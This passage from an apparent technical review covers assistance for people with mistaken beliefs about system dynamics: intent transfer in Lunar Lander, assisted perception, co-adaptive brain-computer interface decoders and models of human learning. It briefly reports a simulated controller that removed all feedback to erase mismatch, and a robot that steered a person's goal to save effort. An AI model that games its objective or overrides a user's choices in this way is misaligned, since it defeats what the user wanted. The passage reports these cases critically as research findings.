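Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by how common each was in training. The proof assumes that people behave the same way when the network is used as they did in training. Shah and colleagues have to make a similar assumption for their planner, that people plan the same way across similar tasks, but they warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

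Suppose a network learns from many travellers who all think the risk is 0.30 but differ in how much they dislike falling (L). It learns to infer L from how often they take the detour. A traveller with an L of 10 then finds out that the true risk is 0.05, and her detours fall from 88% to 5%. Using the relation it learned in training, the network would now infer an L of about −7, as if she enjoyed falling.

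### When a rough belief model is better than none

A rough estimate of beliefs helps most when people's errors are large and the observer knows their direction. The mistaken traveller believes the risk is 0.30, which gives an L of 10. If the observer estimates her belief at 0.15, the inferred L is 30, and if the observer estimates it at 0.60, the inferred L is 0. Both are much closer to 10 than the 110 that comes from assuming she knows the true risk.

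The people also have to share the error. Using 0.15 for the fearful traveller gives her an L of 30, which is 80 too low, whereas using the true risk would have given the correct L. If an observer can't tell the travellers apart, using 0.15 for everyone gives a smaller average error than using the true risk only if more than half of the travellers are mistaken.

The observer needs evidence about the person's beliefs besides the choices used to infer the unknown reward. In Reddy and colleagues' simulations, this evidence came from tasks with known rewards. The possible rewards must also be few enough that different rewards produce different choices. Finally, the belief model must not introduce larger errors than it removes. Shah and colleagues' learned planner did so when it replaced an exact planner for people whose false beliefs barely affected the score.

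An observer can check much of this before relying on the model. The check uses tasks that were left out of the fitting and whose rewards are known, and these tasks should include different prizes and risks. The observer can predict people's choices in them once with the estimated beliefs and once with the true dynamics. If the estimated beliefs don't predict the choices better than the true dynamics do, the observer has no good reason to use them to infer an unknown reward.

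## Assisting users who have the physics wrong

An assistant can use a person's believed dynamics without inferring a reward. When a pilot fires a thruster, the assistant needs to know only where she expects the craft to be a moment later. It can then choose the action that will actually take the craft there. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real transfer and define the user's intent as the next state the user expects.

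### Finding the action that leads where the user expected

At each step, the assistant does four things:

1. It records the state *s* and the user's action, a_user.
2. It uses the estimated beliefs B to predict where the user expects that action to lead.
3. It uses the true dynamics T to predict where each available action would really lead.
4. It carries out the action whose real results are most like the expected ones.

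The KL divergence measures the likeness:

executed action = the *a* that minimises Σ B(s′ | s, a_user) log [B(s′ | s, a_user) / T(s′ | s, a)]

The sum runs over the possible next states. The assistant must already know T and have fitted B using tasks with known rewards, but it doesn't need to know the reward in the current task.

Suppose a thruster adds 2 units of speed and the pilot thinks it adds 1. The craft is at rest and she wants a speed of 1, so she presses the thruster once. Without help, the craft reaches a speed of 2. She tries to lose 1 with the opposite thruster, which is just as strong, and the craft stops. She can go on like this forever without holding a speed of 1. The assistant works out that she expects a speed of 1 and applies half thrust to produce it.

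If both predictions have bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is twice the squared difference between their average speeds. It is 0 for half thrust and 2 for full thrust or no thrust.

The method suits scrambled controls especially well, because another button does what the user expected and the assistant only has to press that one instead. The method helped the simulated users on Reddy and colleagues' grid reach their targets.

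### Twelve players and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people, with an average age of 24, playing Lunar Lander. Players used six actions to control a main engine and two side thrusters, and had to land between two flags at one of nine sites. Seven parameters, including engine power and game speed, set the physics.

Each person practised for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Some had the assistance first, so practice can't easily explain the difference between conditions. A player who starts with assistance has not yet given the assistant any data, so the researchers fitted each player's B to the unassisted play of everyone who had gone before. Afterwards they fitted a model to the player's own unassisted rounds and checked that it matched the first.

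Assisted players landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). The paper gives the rates only in graphs. But since each player took part in both conditions, the test values imply that the average improvement was about three times the standard deviation of the improvements across players, so probably all or nearly all of them improved.

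Players also changed what they were doing more often, from 18 actions per minute to 84. Afterwards they rated their agreement with ten statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows six of the statements.

| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 | < 0.01 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 | > 0.05 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 | < 0.01 |
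| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 | < 0.0001 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 | < 0.001 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 | < 0.001 |

Players felt more in control even though the assistant was replacing their actions. The last two rows show that the game was still hard for them.

### False beliefs or slow reactions?

The study provides strong evidence that the assistance helped these people play this game, but much weaker evidence that they had false beliefs about the physics.

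Game speed affected the fit far more than the other six parameters, so Reddy and colleagues searched over speed alone and left the rest at their default values. The best-fitting speed was lower than the real game's. They think this makes sense because unassisted players seemed to underestimate gravity.

Slow reactions could produce the same fit. Suppose a falling craft gains 1 unit of speed per second, and a player wants to fire the engine when it reaches 4. If she relies on a belief that it gains only 0.8 per second, she fires after 5 seconds. A player who knows the true rate but reacts a second late also fires after 5 seconds. If both wait for a speed of 8, the mistaken player fires after 10 seconds and the slow one after 9. An observer could tell them apart by comparing several target speeds, but only with a model that allows for delay. Reddy and colleagues' model had no parameter for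 delay, so it could only represent any delay as a belief about physics.

One reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper raised a doubt about real-time choices that therefore applies to these players too. The jump to 84 actions per minute shows that players' fingers were fast enough, but the players may still have needed more time to decide what to press. Every player's own data led to the same model, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because people could share a limit on their reactions as easily as a mistaken intuition about gravity.

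The benefit might also come from slowing the craft. Assistance cut its average speed by 30%, and even a player who understood the physics perfectly would probably crash less at a lower speed.

A paused game would be the best control condition for separating false beliefs from slow reactions. The craft would freeze after each step until the player chose an action, with the physics unchanged. Players who misjudge gravity should still fire too late, and the physics fitted to their choices should still be slower than the real game's. Players who only react slowly should land much better, and the fitted physics should be close to the real game's.

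The experimenter could also compare transfer with a plain 30% reduction in speed, to test whether estimating B has any benefit beyond slowing the craft. Some systems already adjust a machine's response without estimating beliefs. *SIMS* (2025) describes a surgical robot that classifies the surgeon's hand movements as coarse or fine and scales its own movements accordingly. If a simple adjustment like this helped lander players as much as transfer did, there would be little reason to estimate what they believe.

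A wrong explanation of a user's errors may do no harm in a game where slower is safer, but it could do harm elsewhere. A pilot who reacts slowly but knows that the thruster adds 2 wants 2 when she presses it. If an assistant attributes her errors to a false belief that the thruster adds only 1, it will give her 1.

### When no action reaches the expected state

In the thruster example, the assistant could use half thrust. If the thruster can only be off or fully on, the assistant can give the pilot a speed of 0 or 2 when she expects 1, and both are off by 1. It could wait for a second press, when she will expect to have gained 2 in all, and then fire once. But by then she may have seen that nothing happened after the first press and changed her plan.

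The formula doesn't help when the dynamics have no randomness, as in Lunar Lander, because the divergence is infinite for every action that misses the expected state, however slightly. The assistant then needs another measure of distance, and the choice can matter a lot. In Reddy and colleagues' moving-point simulation, the user expects a key press to change the point's position, but at first it changes only the speed. If the assistant counts errors in position and speed equally, all four keys are equally wrong. The simulated user still tended to go straight to the target with assistance, so approximate matching can work, but its success depends on details the formula doesn't specify.

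Robot engineers face a similar problem when an operator asks for a movement that the motors can't produce. *Preserving Operator Intent Under Actuation Constraints* (Miao, Han et al., 2026) studies a robot wrist in which two motors jointly produce pitch and roll. In the simplest case, one motor turns at the roll speed plus the pitch speed, and the other at the roll speed minus the pitch speed. Suppose the operator asks for a pitch speed of 3 and a roll speed of 1, which requires motor speeds of 4 and −2, but neither motor can turn faster than 2 in either direction. If the controller cuts the 4 to 2 and leaves the other motor alone, the wrist pitches at 2 and doesn't roll at all. If it halves both motor speeds, the wrist pitches at 1.5 and rolls at 0.5, which keeps the ratio of pitch to roll that the operator asked for.

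When the robot can't fully carry out a command, Miao and colleagues' controller reduces speed before it changes direction. It discards the rest of the command so the robot doesn't lurch to catch up later. Their recordings from a real robot measure how smoothly it moved, but not whether it did what operators expected. Keeping the direction is a sensible rule for a wrist, but a lander that brakes in the right direction at half the expected strength may still crash.

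### When the plan rests on the error

If the assistant can reach every state a user expects, the world will behave as the user thinks it does, and their plan will work. But the assistant looks only one step ahead, so it may find out too late that it can't reach one of those states. Suppose, ignoring gravity, that a craft is falling at a speed of 8, and the pilot thinks each burn of the engine cuts the speed by 4. She plans to coast until the last two steps and then burn twice. Coasting does what she expects, so the assistant sees nothing to correct. When she fires the engine, it can cut the speed by only 2 per step, and the craft lands at a speed of 4.

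Even an assistant that perfectly matches outcomes to people's expectations gives them only what they planned for. The mistaken traveller expects the detour to get her to the town, and it does, so the assistant doesn't change her choice. With a prize of 10 and a detour penalty of 4, she gets 6, when she could have averaged 9 by crossing the bridge.

The assistant could make things worse on the rare trips when she does choose the bridge. She expects a 0.30 chance of falling. If a second, more dangerous bridge really has that risk, its outcomes match her expectations exactly, so the assistant will send her over it instead of the safer one. This happens because the outcomes a person expects from an action can include ones they would much rather avoid.

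The assistant also ignores how bad an unexpected result would be. Suppose the traveller is certain she will arrive. One route gets her there 95% of the time and otherwise kills her, and another gets her there 90% of the time and otherwise brings her back to the start. The divergences are 0.05 and 0.11, so the assistant picks the route that might kill her. To avoid this, it would have to know something about what she wants.

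The same difficulty arises when people ask for help in words. *BASIS* (2026) tests whether AI systems notice that a request rests on a false belief. In its example, a programmer sees an error message about a missing Python module and misreads the cause. Doing what the programmer asks doesn't fix the error, because the solution is to switch to a different software environment.

An assistant that inferred the user's goal could pursue it even when the user's plan was bad, and many shared-control systems do infer goals. They raise the probability of a goal whenever the user's input points towards it. But *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) shows that the accumulated evidence can cause an unbounded lag when the user changes their mind. If each input adds 1 to the log-odds of one goal over another, a user who has steered towards the first for 30 steps must steer towards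 the second for another 30 before the two are equally likely again. Internal-to-real transfer responds to a change of goal at once, because it uses only the current input.

### Changing the controls

The table compares transfer with other ways of helping.

| Form of help | What it changes | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-to-real transfer | The action carried out | Estimates of B and T | Leaves a mistaken plan in place |
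| Goal inference | The action carried out | A list of possible goals | Slow when the goal changes |
| Personal control mapping | What each input does | The user's answers about which input suits which movement | Covers single movements, not longer plans |
| Altered display | What the user sees | A model of how the user reads the display | The display is false |
| Training | The user's beliefs | Knowledge of T and a way to teach it | People may know the truth and still not act on it |

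A designer can build a personal control mapping by asking users how they expect the controls to work. Li, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control*, showed people a movement of a seven-jointed robot arm and asked which push of a joystick they would use to produce it. They then trained a neural network to convert each push into the command that brings the robot closest to the next state the user intended. Transfer has the same goal, but here users answer without time pressure, so slow reactions can't be mistaken for false beliefs. The robot can also always reach the intended state, because it has just made that movement.

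Few people would want to answer hundreds of such questions, so Li and colleagues added three assumptions about what people expect. A push twice as hard should move the robot twice as far, the opposite push should undo a movement, and the same push should have a similar effect at nearby positions. Ten volunteers answered 7, 10 or 30 questions, depending on the task. With the assumptions, they finished faster, moved the robot along shorter paths and spent less time undoing mistakes than with the original controls or a mapping trained on their answers alone. Some people got stuck with the answers-only mapping because no push moved the arm the way they wanted.

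These assumptions suit a slow-moving arm better than a lander. If the moving point starts at rest, pressing right and then left leaves it 0.01 to the right of where it started, so the second press doesn't undo the first.

Designers can also make the controls more predictable for everyone. *Disentangling Coordiante Frames for Task Specific Motion Retargeting in Teleoperation* (2025) cites a finding that people perform significantly worse once the directions of their hand movements and the robot's differ by more than 30 degrees. Under a common control scheme, the same joystick input turns a robot's gripper differently after the gripper rotates 90 degrees. *Point and Go* (2025) redefines the axes so that the input always has the same effect. Rajapakshe, Odobez and Senft (2025), in *Giving Sense to Inputs*, tie joystick movements to a planned path for the arm. In a study with 20 participants,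 their controls reduced workload and were easier to use than a baseline mapping. Three wheelchair users then tried the controls on everyday tasks and painting.

A more elaborate mapping isn't always better. *Investigating the Benefits of Nonlinear Action Maps in Data-Driven Teleoperation* (2024) found few statistical differences in success rates or users' opinions among several learned mappings.

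### Estimating what operators expect

*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) allows for an operator whose understanding of how the robot will act is incomplete or wrong. The controller updates its estimate of the operator's behaviour as they work together. This estimate can be enough to adjust the assistance, but we can't tell from it whether an odd input came from a false belief or from something else.

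*Evaluation of "As-Intended" Vehicle Dynamics using the Active Inference Framework* (2025), a study by Honda and the University of Tokyo, comes closer to estimating B. It models what a driver has learned about the vehicle's dynamics, and concludes that errors in this learned model are critical to whether the driver can steer as intended, regardless of skill. It is meant to help engineers evaluate vehicles, so it measures the mismatch but doesn't correct the driver's actions.

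Falcone (2026), in *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator*, warns against a controller that only minimises the difference between what operators expect and what they perceive. Their expectations are hidden, and the controller can remove every mismatch by removing the feedback, as happened in simulation. Falcone's alternative uses eye movements and pupil size to infer how far the operator experiences the device as part of their body. It raised simulated operators' scores from 0.76 to 1.66 on a scale from 0 to 2, but no real operators have tested it yet.

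Internal-to-real transfer avoids the problem of removing feedback because it must produce the result the user expected from a given input. Doing nothing matches that expectation well only when the user expected nothing to happen. The method still depends on inferring users' hidden expectations from their actions, and none of these three recent studies combines that inference with transfer.

### Changing what the user sees

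An assistant can change what the user sees and leave every action to the user. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, model how a user turns observations into a belief state. Their assistant then shows the observation that should bring that belief state closest to its own estimate of the world. Like transfer, this doesn't require knowing the user's current goal.

Twelve people drove a simulated car with a video feed that kept freezing for five steps at a time. They could tell it was delayed but steered as if it were live. When the assistant replaced the frozen images with predictions of the current view, they drove much better (F(1,11) = 41.01, p < 0.001).

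The same people played a version of Lunar Lander in which they had to use two side thrusters to keep the craft level. From their play, the assistant inferred that they underestimated the tilt, so it exaggerated the tilt indicator. They then kept the craft more level (F(1,11) = 6.30, p < 0.05). The evidence is weaker here because everyone played without help first, so practice could have helped. The researchers point out that performance improved sharply when the assistance began, which gradual practice wouldn't easily explain.

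The improvement doesn't prove that players misread the tilt. Suppose the craft tilts by 10° and a thruster burst corrects 5°, but a player thinks it corrects 10°. She fires once, which leaves a tilt of 5°. If the indicator shows 20° instead, she fires twice and levels the craft, even though she could read the original indicator correctly.

The 2018 and 2020 studies thus offer different explanations for people's trouble with much the same game. The 2018 model assumes that players see the state correctly and attributes their trouble to false beliefs about the physics, while the 2020 model assumes that they choose well for the state they perceive and attributes their trouble to misperceiving it. A model with both kinds of error, fitted to play in which the experimenter varied the display and the thrusters separately, could show how much each contributes.

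### Training the user

Training changes B itself, so it can help when the whole plan is based on a mistake. Once the mistaken traveller accepts that the true risk is 0.05, she will usually cross the bridge, which next-state matching could not achieve.

But people don't always act on what they know, as the drivers with the delayed video show. Practice has limits too, since the lander players still found the game unintuitive after up to 18 practice rounds. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), participants practised with a remote-controlled robot until they felt comfortable, and later rated the statement "The robot did what I expected it to do." Ending practice when people feel comfortable is easy, but they can still hold a false belief that the practice task never exposes.

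Teaching also takes up the user's attention. Zhu and colleagues model an assistant that incurs a penalty for each piece of help, reflecting the mental effort the help demands and the computation needed to produce it. The assistant must also predict how its help will change what the user remembers, which makes planning much harder than choosing a single action.

Transfer and training can work against each other. If the assistant always halves the thrust, the pilot sees the craft gain 1 unit of speed with every press, as she expected, and has no reason to revise her belief. That is fine while the assistant is there, but if she will one day have to fly without it, she would be better off learning that the thruster adds 2 units.

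## When the internal model changes while it is being estimated

An assistant that always halves the thrust doesn't change a pilot's belief about the thruster only if it has estimated that belief correctly. Suppose each press of the thruster would add 2 units of speed without the assistant, the pilot expects 1.5, and the assistant estimates that she expects 1. The assistant delivers 1, so the craft seems weaker than she thought, and she lowers her expectation. If the assistant never revises its estimate, she will eventually learn to expect 1, and the estimate that was wrong at first will be correct.

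When an assistant revises its estimate of what a person believes, that belief can change in response. Suppose a pilot expects 1.5 from her craft, while the assistant estimates that she expects 1 and delivers that. If she then moves her expectation halfway to what the craft did, and the assistant moves its estimate halfway to what she expected, both reach 1.25 after one flight. If both move the whole way instead, she will expect 1 and the assistant will deliver 1.5, and they will keep swapping these numbers after every flight. If only one of them moved the whole way and the other stayed still, they would agree after one flight.

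As a person learns, their believed dynamics B move towards the dynamics they experience, and an assistant changes those dynamics. Researchers call this mutual change co-adaptation. A fixed estimate of B can't track it. Reddy and colleagues, for example, fitted B to unassisted play, so their assistant couldn't allow for anything players learned during 45 assisted rounds.

### Two gains that must multiply to 1

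A brain-computer interface has the same problem if its mapping, also called the decoder, keeps changing. We can reduce the interface to two numbers. To move the cursor by 1, the user produces activity *u*, and the decoder multiplies it by *d*. The cursor moves by *ud*, so the error is e = 1 − ud. Each learner follows the gradient of the squared error, changing its own number in the direction that reduces the error:

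new u = u + α d e

new d = d + β u e

Here α and β are the learning rates, which absorb the factor of 2 from the derivative. If the user plans from an internal model, we can infer what she believes from *u*, because someone who thinks the decoder multiplies by 2 will produce *u* = 0.5.

Near u = d = 1, the user's change raises the product by about αe and the decoder's change raises it by about βe. Therefore

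new e ≈ (1 − α − β) e

A learner with a rate of 1.2 and a fixed partner multiplies the error by −0.2 at each step, so it overshoots slightly and then settles. When both learn at a rate of 1.2, the multiplier is about −1.4. The table starts from u = 0.9 and d = 1.

| Step | Error when only the user learns | Error when both learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
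| 3 | −0.0008 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.36 |

The swings eventually stop growing, and the cursor then alternates between stopping 0.47 short and overshooting by 0.30. Testing this decoder on a practised user who had stopped learning would have revealed no problem.

Every pair with ud = 1 gives perfect control, so when the learning rates are low enough for the error to vanish, they also help determine which of these pairs the user and decoder reach. Suppose the user starts at u = 0.5, believing that the decoder multiplies by 2, while d is really 1. If both learn slowly but the decoder learns four times as fast as the user, they finish near u = 0.71 and d = 1.41. If the user instead learns four times as fast as the decoder, they finish near u = 0.93 and d = 1.07. Her belief ends up accurate in both cases, but the decoder has also changed, partly because of her initial mistake.

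The squared error doesn't hold *u* and *d* at any one point on the curve ud = 1. Small random changes can move them along it while the cursor keeps working perfectly, so good control isn't evidence that B has stopped moving. The safe learning rates also change along the curve, because each step multiplies a small error by 1 − αd² − βu². With both rates at 0.5, one step removes a small error at u = d = 1, but at u = 0.5 and d = 2 the multiplier is −1.125 and the error grows.

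### Why decoders change anyway

Wilson, Stein and colleagues explain in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* that the decoder in an implanted interface needs frequent recalibration because changes in neural activity accumulate over time. These changes can also mislead an observer who is estimating the user's beliefs. If an electrode stops picking up one neuron, the belief fitted to the recordings will change even though the user's actual belief has not.

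According to the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, completely retraining the decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, while occasional adjustments lead to signs of skill like those seen with fixed decoders. In the two-gain example, complete retraining gives the user a new *d* each morning, so the previous day's *u* is wrong again.

The main evidence that animals can learn alongside a changing decoder comes from monkey experiments by Orsborn and colleagues (2014), described in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024). The monkeys developed stable patterns of neural activity even though the decoder was adapting. This stability was accompanied by good control that they recovered quickly each day and that resisted interference when the context changed. How much their neural activity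 changed depended partly on how much the decoder adapted, so a decoder meant to follow the user's activity also shapes it.

### Can two learners do better than one?

In *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (2013), Merel, Fox and colleagues modelled the user and the decoder as two agents solving a joint control problem with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Performance in their simulations improved roughly as real performance does. They then proposed a modified rule for updating the decoder.

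Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under their assumptions, co-adaptation can't beat the best fixed decoder combined with optimal learning by the user. The two-gain example is consistent with this, because the user can reach zero error alone when the decoder is fixed at 1.

But a designer may not know which fixed decoder is best. If the user learns at a rate of 0.5 and *d* is fixed at 0.1, each step removes 0.5% of the error, so halving it takes about 138 steps, compared with one step when *d* is 1. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) shows that, under mild assumptions, co-adaptive learning can outperform learning with a fixed decoder. This needn't conflict with the result from Merel and colleagues, who compare co-adaptation with an ideal decoder that someone has already found. Finding that decoder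 requires an accurate model of how the user will learn.

Müller and colleagues (2017) studied the learning rates. By Madduri's account, they modelled the user and the machine as two linear systems that share a cost function, each estimating the other's parameters as it learns. They then had people track a target along a line with a computer mouse. As the model predicted, performance was best when the decoder's learning rate stayed within a certain range.

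The *Neural Plasticity* review concludes from such models that the algorithm's learning rate should match the user's. But in the two-gain example, two matching rates of 1.2 fail because the rates must sum to less than 2. A user who learns at 1.2 needs a decoder that learns at less than 0.8.

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines* (2023) makes the broader criticism that earlier models mostly assumed how people adapt to an adaptive machine, without testing it. The study therefore had people play games against several learning algorithms.

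### A game with a penalty for effort

Madduri also treats the interface as a game, in which each side has its own cost. For a target at 1, the simplest version is

user's cost = (1 − ud)² + λu²

decoder's cost = (1 − ud)² + λd²

The added terms penalise effort. If λ is between 0 and 1 and the same for both learners, the line of end points shrinks to two points, u = d = √(1 − λ) and u = d = −√(1 − λ). At the second point, the user pushes left to go right and the decoder reverses the push. If λ is above 1, both learners do best by doing nothing.

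Madduri analyzes stability when λ is 0.5. In that case, small changes in one learner near the end point don't affect the other's gradient, so each converges as long as its own rate is below 2 (in the units used above). Two rates of 1.2 would be stable together, but *ud* is only 0.5, so the cursor stops halfway to the target. With λ at 0.1, the cursor gets 90% of the way, but two equal rates have to stay below about 1.11. A larger penalty therefore makes learning more stable but the cursor less accurate. An engineer can set the decoder's penalty but not the user's dislike of effort.

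### Fourteen people and a changing decoder

To test these predictions, Madduri recruited 14 people to steer a cursor with their forearm muscles. An array of 64 electrodes on the skin recorded muscle activity, and a decoder turned it into cursor velocity. Each person followed an unpredictably moving target for 16 trials of five minutes. The decoder started each trial with random weights. About every 20 seconds, the computer calculated the decoder that would have best driven the cursor towards the target over that period, with a penalty on large weights. It then mixed the result with the old decoder:

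new decoder = k × old decoder + (1 − k) × best recent decoder

*k* was 0.75 in slow trials and 0.25 in fast trials. After three updates, or roughly a minute, the original weights still made up 42% of a slow decoder but less than 2% of a fast one. The experiment also compared two penalty sizes and two kinds of random start, giving eight combinations.

People tracked the target better by the end of a trial than at the start, and they improved more with the slow decoder (p = 0.0001). The penalty and the random start did not significantly affect how much they improved (p = 0.33 and 0.67).

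The slow decoder's advantage fits the theory, but it isn't strong evidence that two learners were disturbing each other. A fast decoder also copies more of the random variation in each 20 seconds of muscle activity, as Madduri acknowledges, so it might do worse even with a user who wasn't learning. Running both decoders on a simulated user with fixed behaviour would show how much of the difference comes from noise. The users' learning rates were also unknown, so the experiment couldn't show the limit beyond which the user and decoder become unstable together.

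Madduri then estimated how each person turned what they saw into muscle activity. For each 20-second window, a linear regression, which Madduri calls the user's encoder, predicted muscle activity from the target's position and velocity and the cursor's errors in both. Passing the predicted activity back through the decoder reproduced the cursor's movements fairly well, with an average R² of 0.72 for position and 0.75 for velocity. Encoders changed during trials, but they changed less when the decoder was fast, perhaps because people couldn't keep up with it.

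Changing the decoder penalty changed the users' effort as well as the decoder's, and revealed individual preferences between moving the cursor fast and saving effort. These preferences matter when inferring a user's beliefs from an encoder. If the decoder becomes half as responsive, two users who both know exactly what it does may still respond differently. One may work twice as hard to maintain the cursor's speed, while the other keeps her effort the same and accepts a slower cursor.

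### Who changed, the user or the errors?

The research team published its framework in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, quotes Amy Orsborn, one of the team's leaders, as saying that engineers previously designed such interfaces ad hoc. Waggoner (2026), in a reply titled *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, praises the work but argues that the estimated encoders don't uniquely identify how the user adapts.

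A changing decoder changes the errors a user faces, which are part of the regression's data. Suppose a person pushes in proportion to the cursor's error but never harder than 2 units. While the cursor is typically 4 units off to one side or the other, the regression estimates a gain of 0.5. Once the decoder has improved and the errors are about 1 unit, the estimate is 1. Her encoder's gain seems to have doubled, though she has followed the same rule all along.

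Waggoner's formal proof covers the reverse mistake, in which a user changes but the estimates don't. A user whose gain is 1.5 for half of a window and 0.5 for the other half can produce the same estimate as one whose gain stays at 1. This is less of a problem for Madduri, who reports changes from one window to the next. The example with the limited push is more serious, but it requires a nonlinear response, because a regression on a purely linear user would return the same gain whatever the errors were. How nonlinear people's responses are is still an open question here.

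One of Madduri's findings doesn't depend on the regression. Users did better in the second eight trials than in the first eight, although the decoder settings were the same. The decoder was reset to a random state at the start of every trial, so most of this improvement probably came from the users. This shows that they learned something, but it doesn't identify the rule they learned by.

Waggoner suggests three remedies. The experimenter could add small random changes to the decoder, which the user's behaviour can't have caused, and see how the user responds. The analyst could model the user's hidden state explicitly and restrict how it may change. Experiments could also run longer without resetting the decoder, which would help to separate temporary adjustments from lasting ones.

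### A model of how someone learns

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, take the second of these routes. They treat a person's learning as a dynamical system, meaning a rule that turns the present state into the next one. Its state is the person's internal model, which they describe with a set of numbers θ, such as how strongly a robot arm responds to commands:

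θ(t+1) = f(θ(0), everything seen and done up to t+1)

The rule *f* is unknown, and nobody can observe θ. Tian and colleagues therefore record people who are still learning to control a robot. They assume that each action is soft-optimal for the θ of that moment, and look for the *f* and the starting θ that maximise

Σ log π(a_t | s_t; θ_t)

The person's policy changes whenever θ does, so a computer would have to solve a planning problem for every moment of every recording. Tian and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the person has quadratic costs and thinks the physics is linear. Standard control theory then gives a formula for the best action and for how that action changes with θ. The researchers represent *f* with a transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, so they don't have to decide in advance whether people learn by Bayes' rule or in some other way.

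The first experiments used simulated learners who were finding out how a lander or a robot arm responds. One type of learner adjusted θ a little after every observation, and another ignored small surprises. With 50 demonstrations for each task, the predictions of θ became more accurate as the fit to the actions improved.

### Teaching by exaggeration

A robot that can predict how someone's internal model will change can plan actions to change it. Tian and colleagues make θ part of the state that the robot plans over. The robot's command is averaged with the person's, and its reward decreases as θ gets further from the truth and as the robot alters the person's commands more.

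The assistant's best plan can be to exaggerate the effect of an action. Suppose the pilot expects the thruster to add 1 when it really adds 2, and each press moves her expectation a quarter of the way towards what she sees. With the real thruster, her expectation goes from 1 to 1.25, then 1.44, then 1.58. If the assistant makes a single press add 5, she reaches 2 at once. Under internal-to-real transfer, the press would have added 1, as she expected, and she would have learned nothing. But the plan relies on the assistant knowing how fast she learns. If she moves halfway towards what she sees, the exaggerated press will leave her expecting 3, which is as far from the true value as her original expectation was.

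In the user study, people guided a real robot arm around four targets by pointing a finger at a webcam, while the software made the arm drift in one direction. Twelve people practised without help to provide data for *f*, and ten others then tried the arm both with and without teaching. The robot did exaggerate the drift at first. People's commands were closer to the best ones when the robot taught them (F(1,19) = 12.94, p = 0.001), but they didn't feel that they controlled the arm better (p = 0.69) or understood it better (p = 0.30).

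The improved commands are evidence that this kind of influence can help, but weaker evidence that people's internal models improved. The robot contributed half of every command while the researchers measured performance, and it may have moved the arm to places from which steering was easier. A good follow-up would switch the teaching off without warning, as on a catch trial, and test whether the taught group still steered better. Participants did not feel that they had improved, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the short sessions, since each attempt lasted about a minute.

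### A changed belief or a changed preference

In Tian and colleagues' equations, θ can represent the person's goal, the weights in their reward function or their beliefs about the physics. The fitting procedure is the same in each case, and the modeller chooses which of the three can change.

The choice can decide the result. Suppose a pilot wants to remove some unwanted speed *v* and picks the thrust *a* that minimises

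(v − ba)² + ra²

where *b* is the speed she thinks each unit of thrust removes and *r* is how much she dislikes using fuel. The best thrust is bv/(b² + r). At the start, b is 1 and r is 0, so she fires *v* units. An hour later she fires half as much. She may have learned that the thruster is twice as strong (b = 2, r = 0), or she may believe what she always did and have started to care about fuel (b = 1, r = 1). A model that lets only *b* change will report learning in both cases. Tiredness could have a similar effect in an interface that runs on muscle activity, because it raises the price of effort gradually, just as practice changes a belief gradually.

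The observer can use the timing of a change in the pilot's behavior as a clue to its cause. Her beliefs should change after a surprise, so if the craft has been doing exactly what she expected, a change in *r* is the more likely explanation. Timing isn't decisive, because a frightening surprise could also change what she wants.

A stronger check is to repeat a task with a known reward at intervals while the person learns. The experimenter could pay the pilot only for removing speed and refill the tank for free. She will still fire half as much if she now thinks the thruster is twice as strong, but will go back to firing *v* if she was saving fuel. The test has to be short, or what she learns from it will change the belief it was meant to measure.

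Sometimes the same episode can be described as a change in what a person wants or in what she believes. Tian and colleagues simulated a person steering a robot arm towards one of three trays, unaware that only one had enough room. They model the robot as changing the person's goal, but note that her reward could also be treated as fixed while her subgoal changed. In that case, she always wanted a tray with space and learned which one had it. The robot was not told to persuade anyone. It was rewarded for finishing the task with little intervention, and it pushed harder early on because changing the person's mind would save effort later. The distinction matters because this plan would help her if she was wrong about the trays, but would override what she wanted if she had her own reason for choosing another one.

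### Slow updates, taking turns and learning models

Designers have three main ways to deal with a user who is still learning, and they differ in what they assume about that learning.

| Approach | Assumption about the user's learning | How a change in reward can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow updating | The user adjusts and settles faster than the machine changes | The machine gradually absorbs the new preference as if it were a new belief |
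| Taking turns | The user can hold still while the machine updates | A preference that changes between turns looks like something learned |
| Explicit learning model | The model can represent the user's learning rule, and the rule resembles that of the people it was fitted to | The fitted rule treats the change as learning unless a known reward pins it down |

Slow updating requires the least knowledge about the user. In the two-gain example, a decoder with a rate near zero is safe with any user whose rate is below 2. But people seem to learn at more than one speed, as the two-rate model of reaching suggests, so a decoder that is slow compared with someone's quick adjustments may still be fast compared with their lasting ones. A very slow decoder may also fail to keep up with drifting neural signals.

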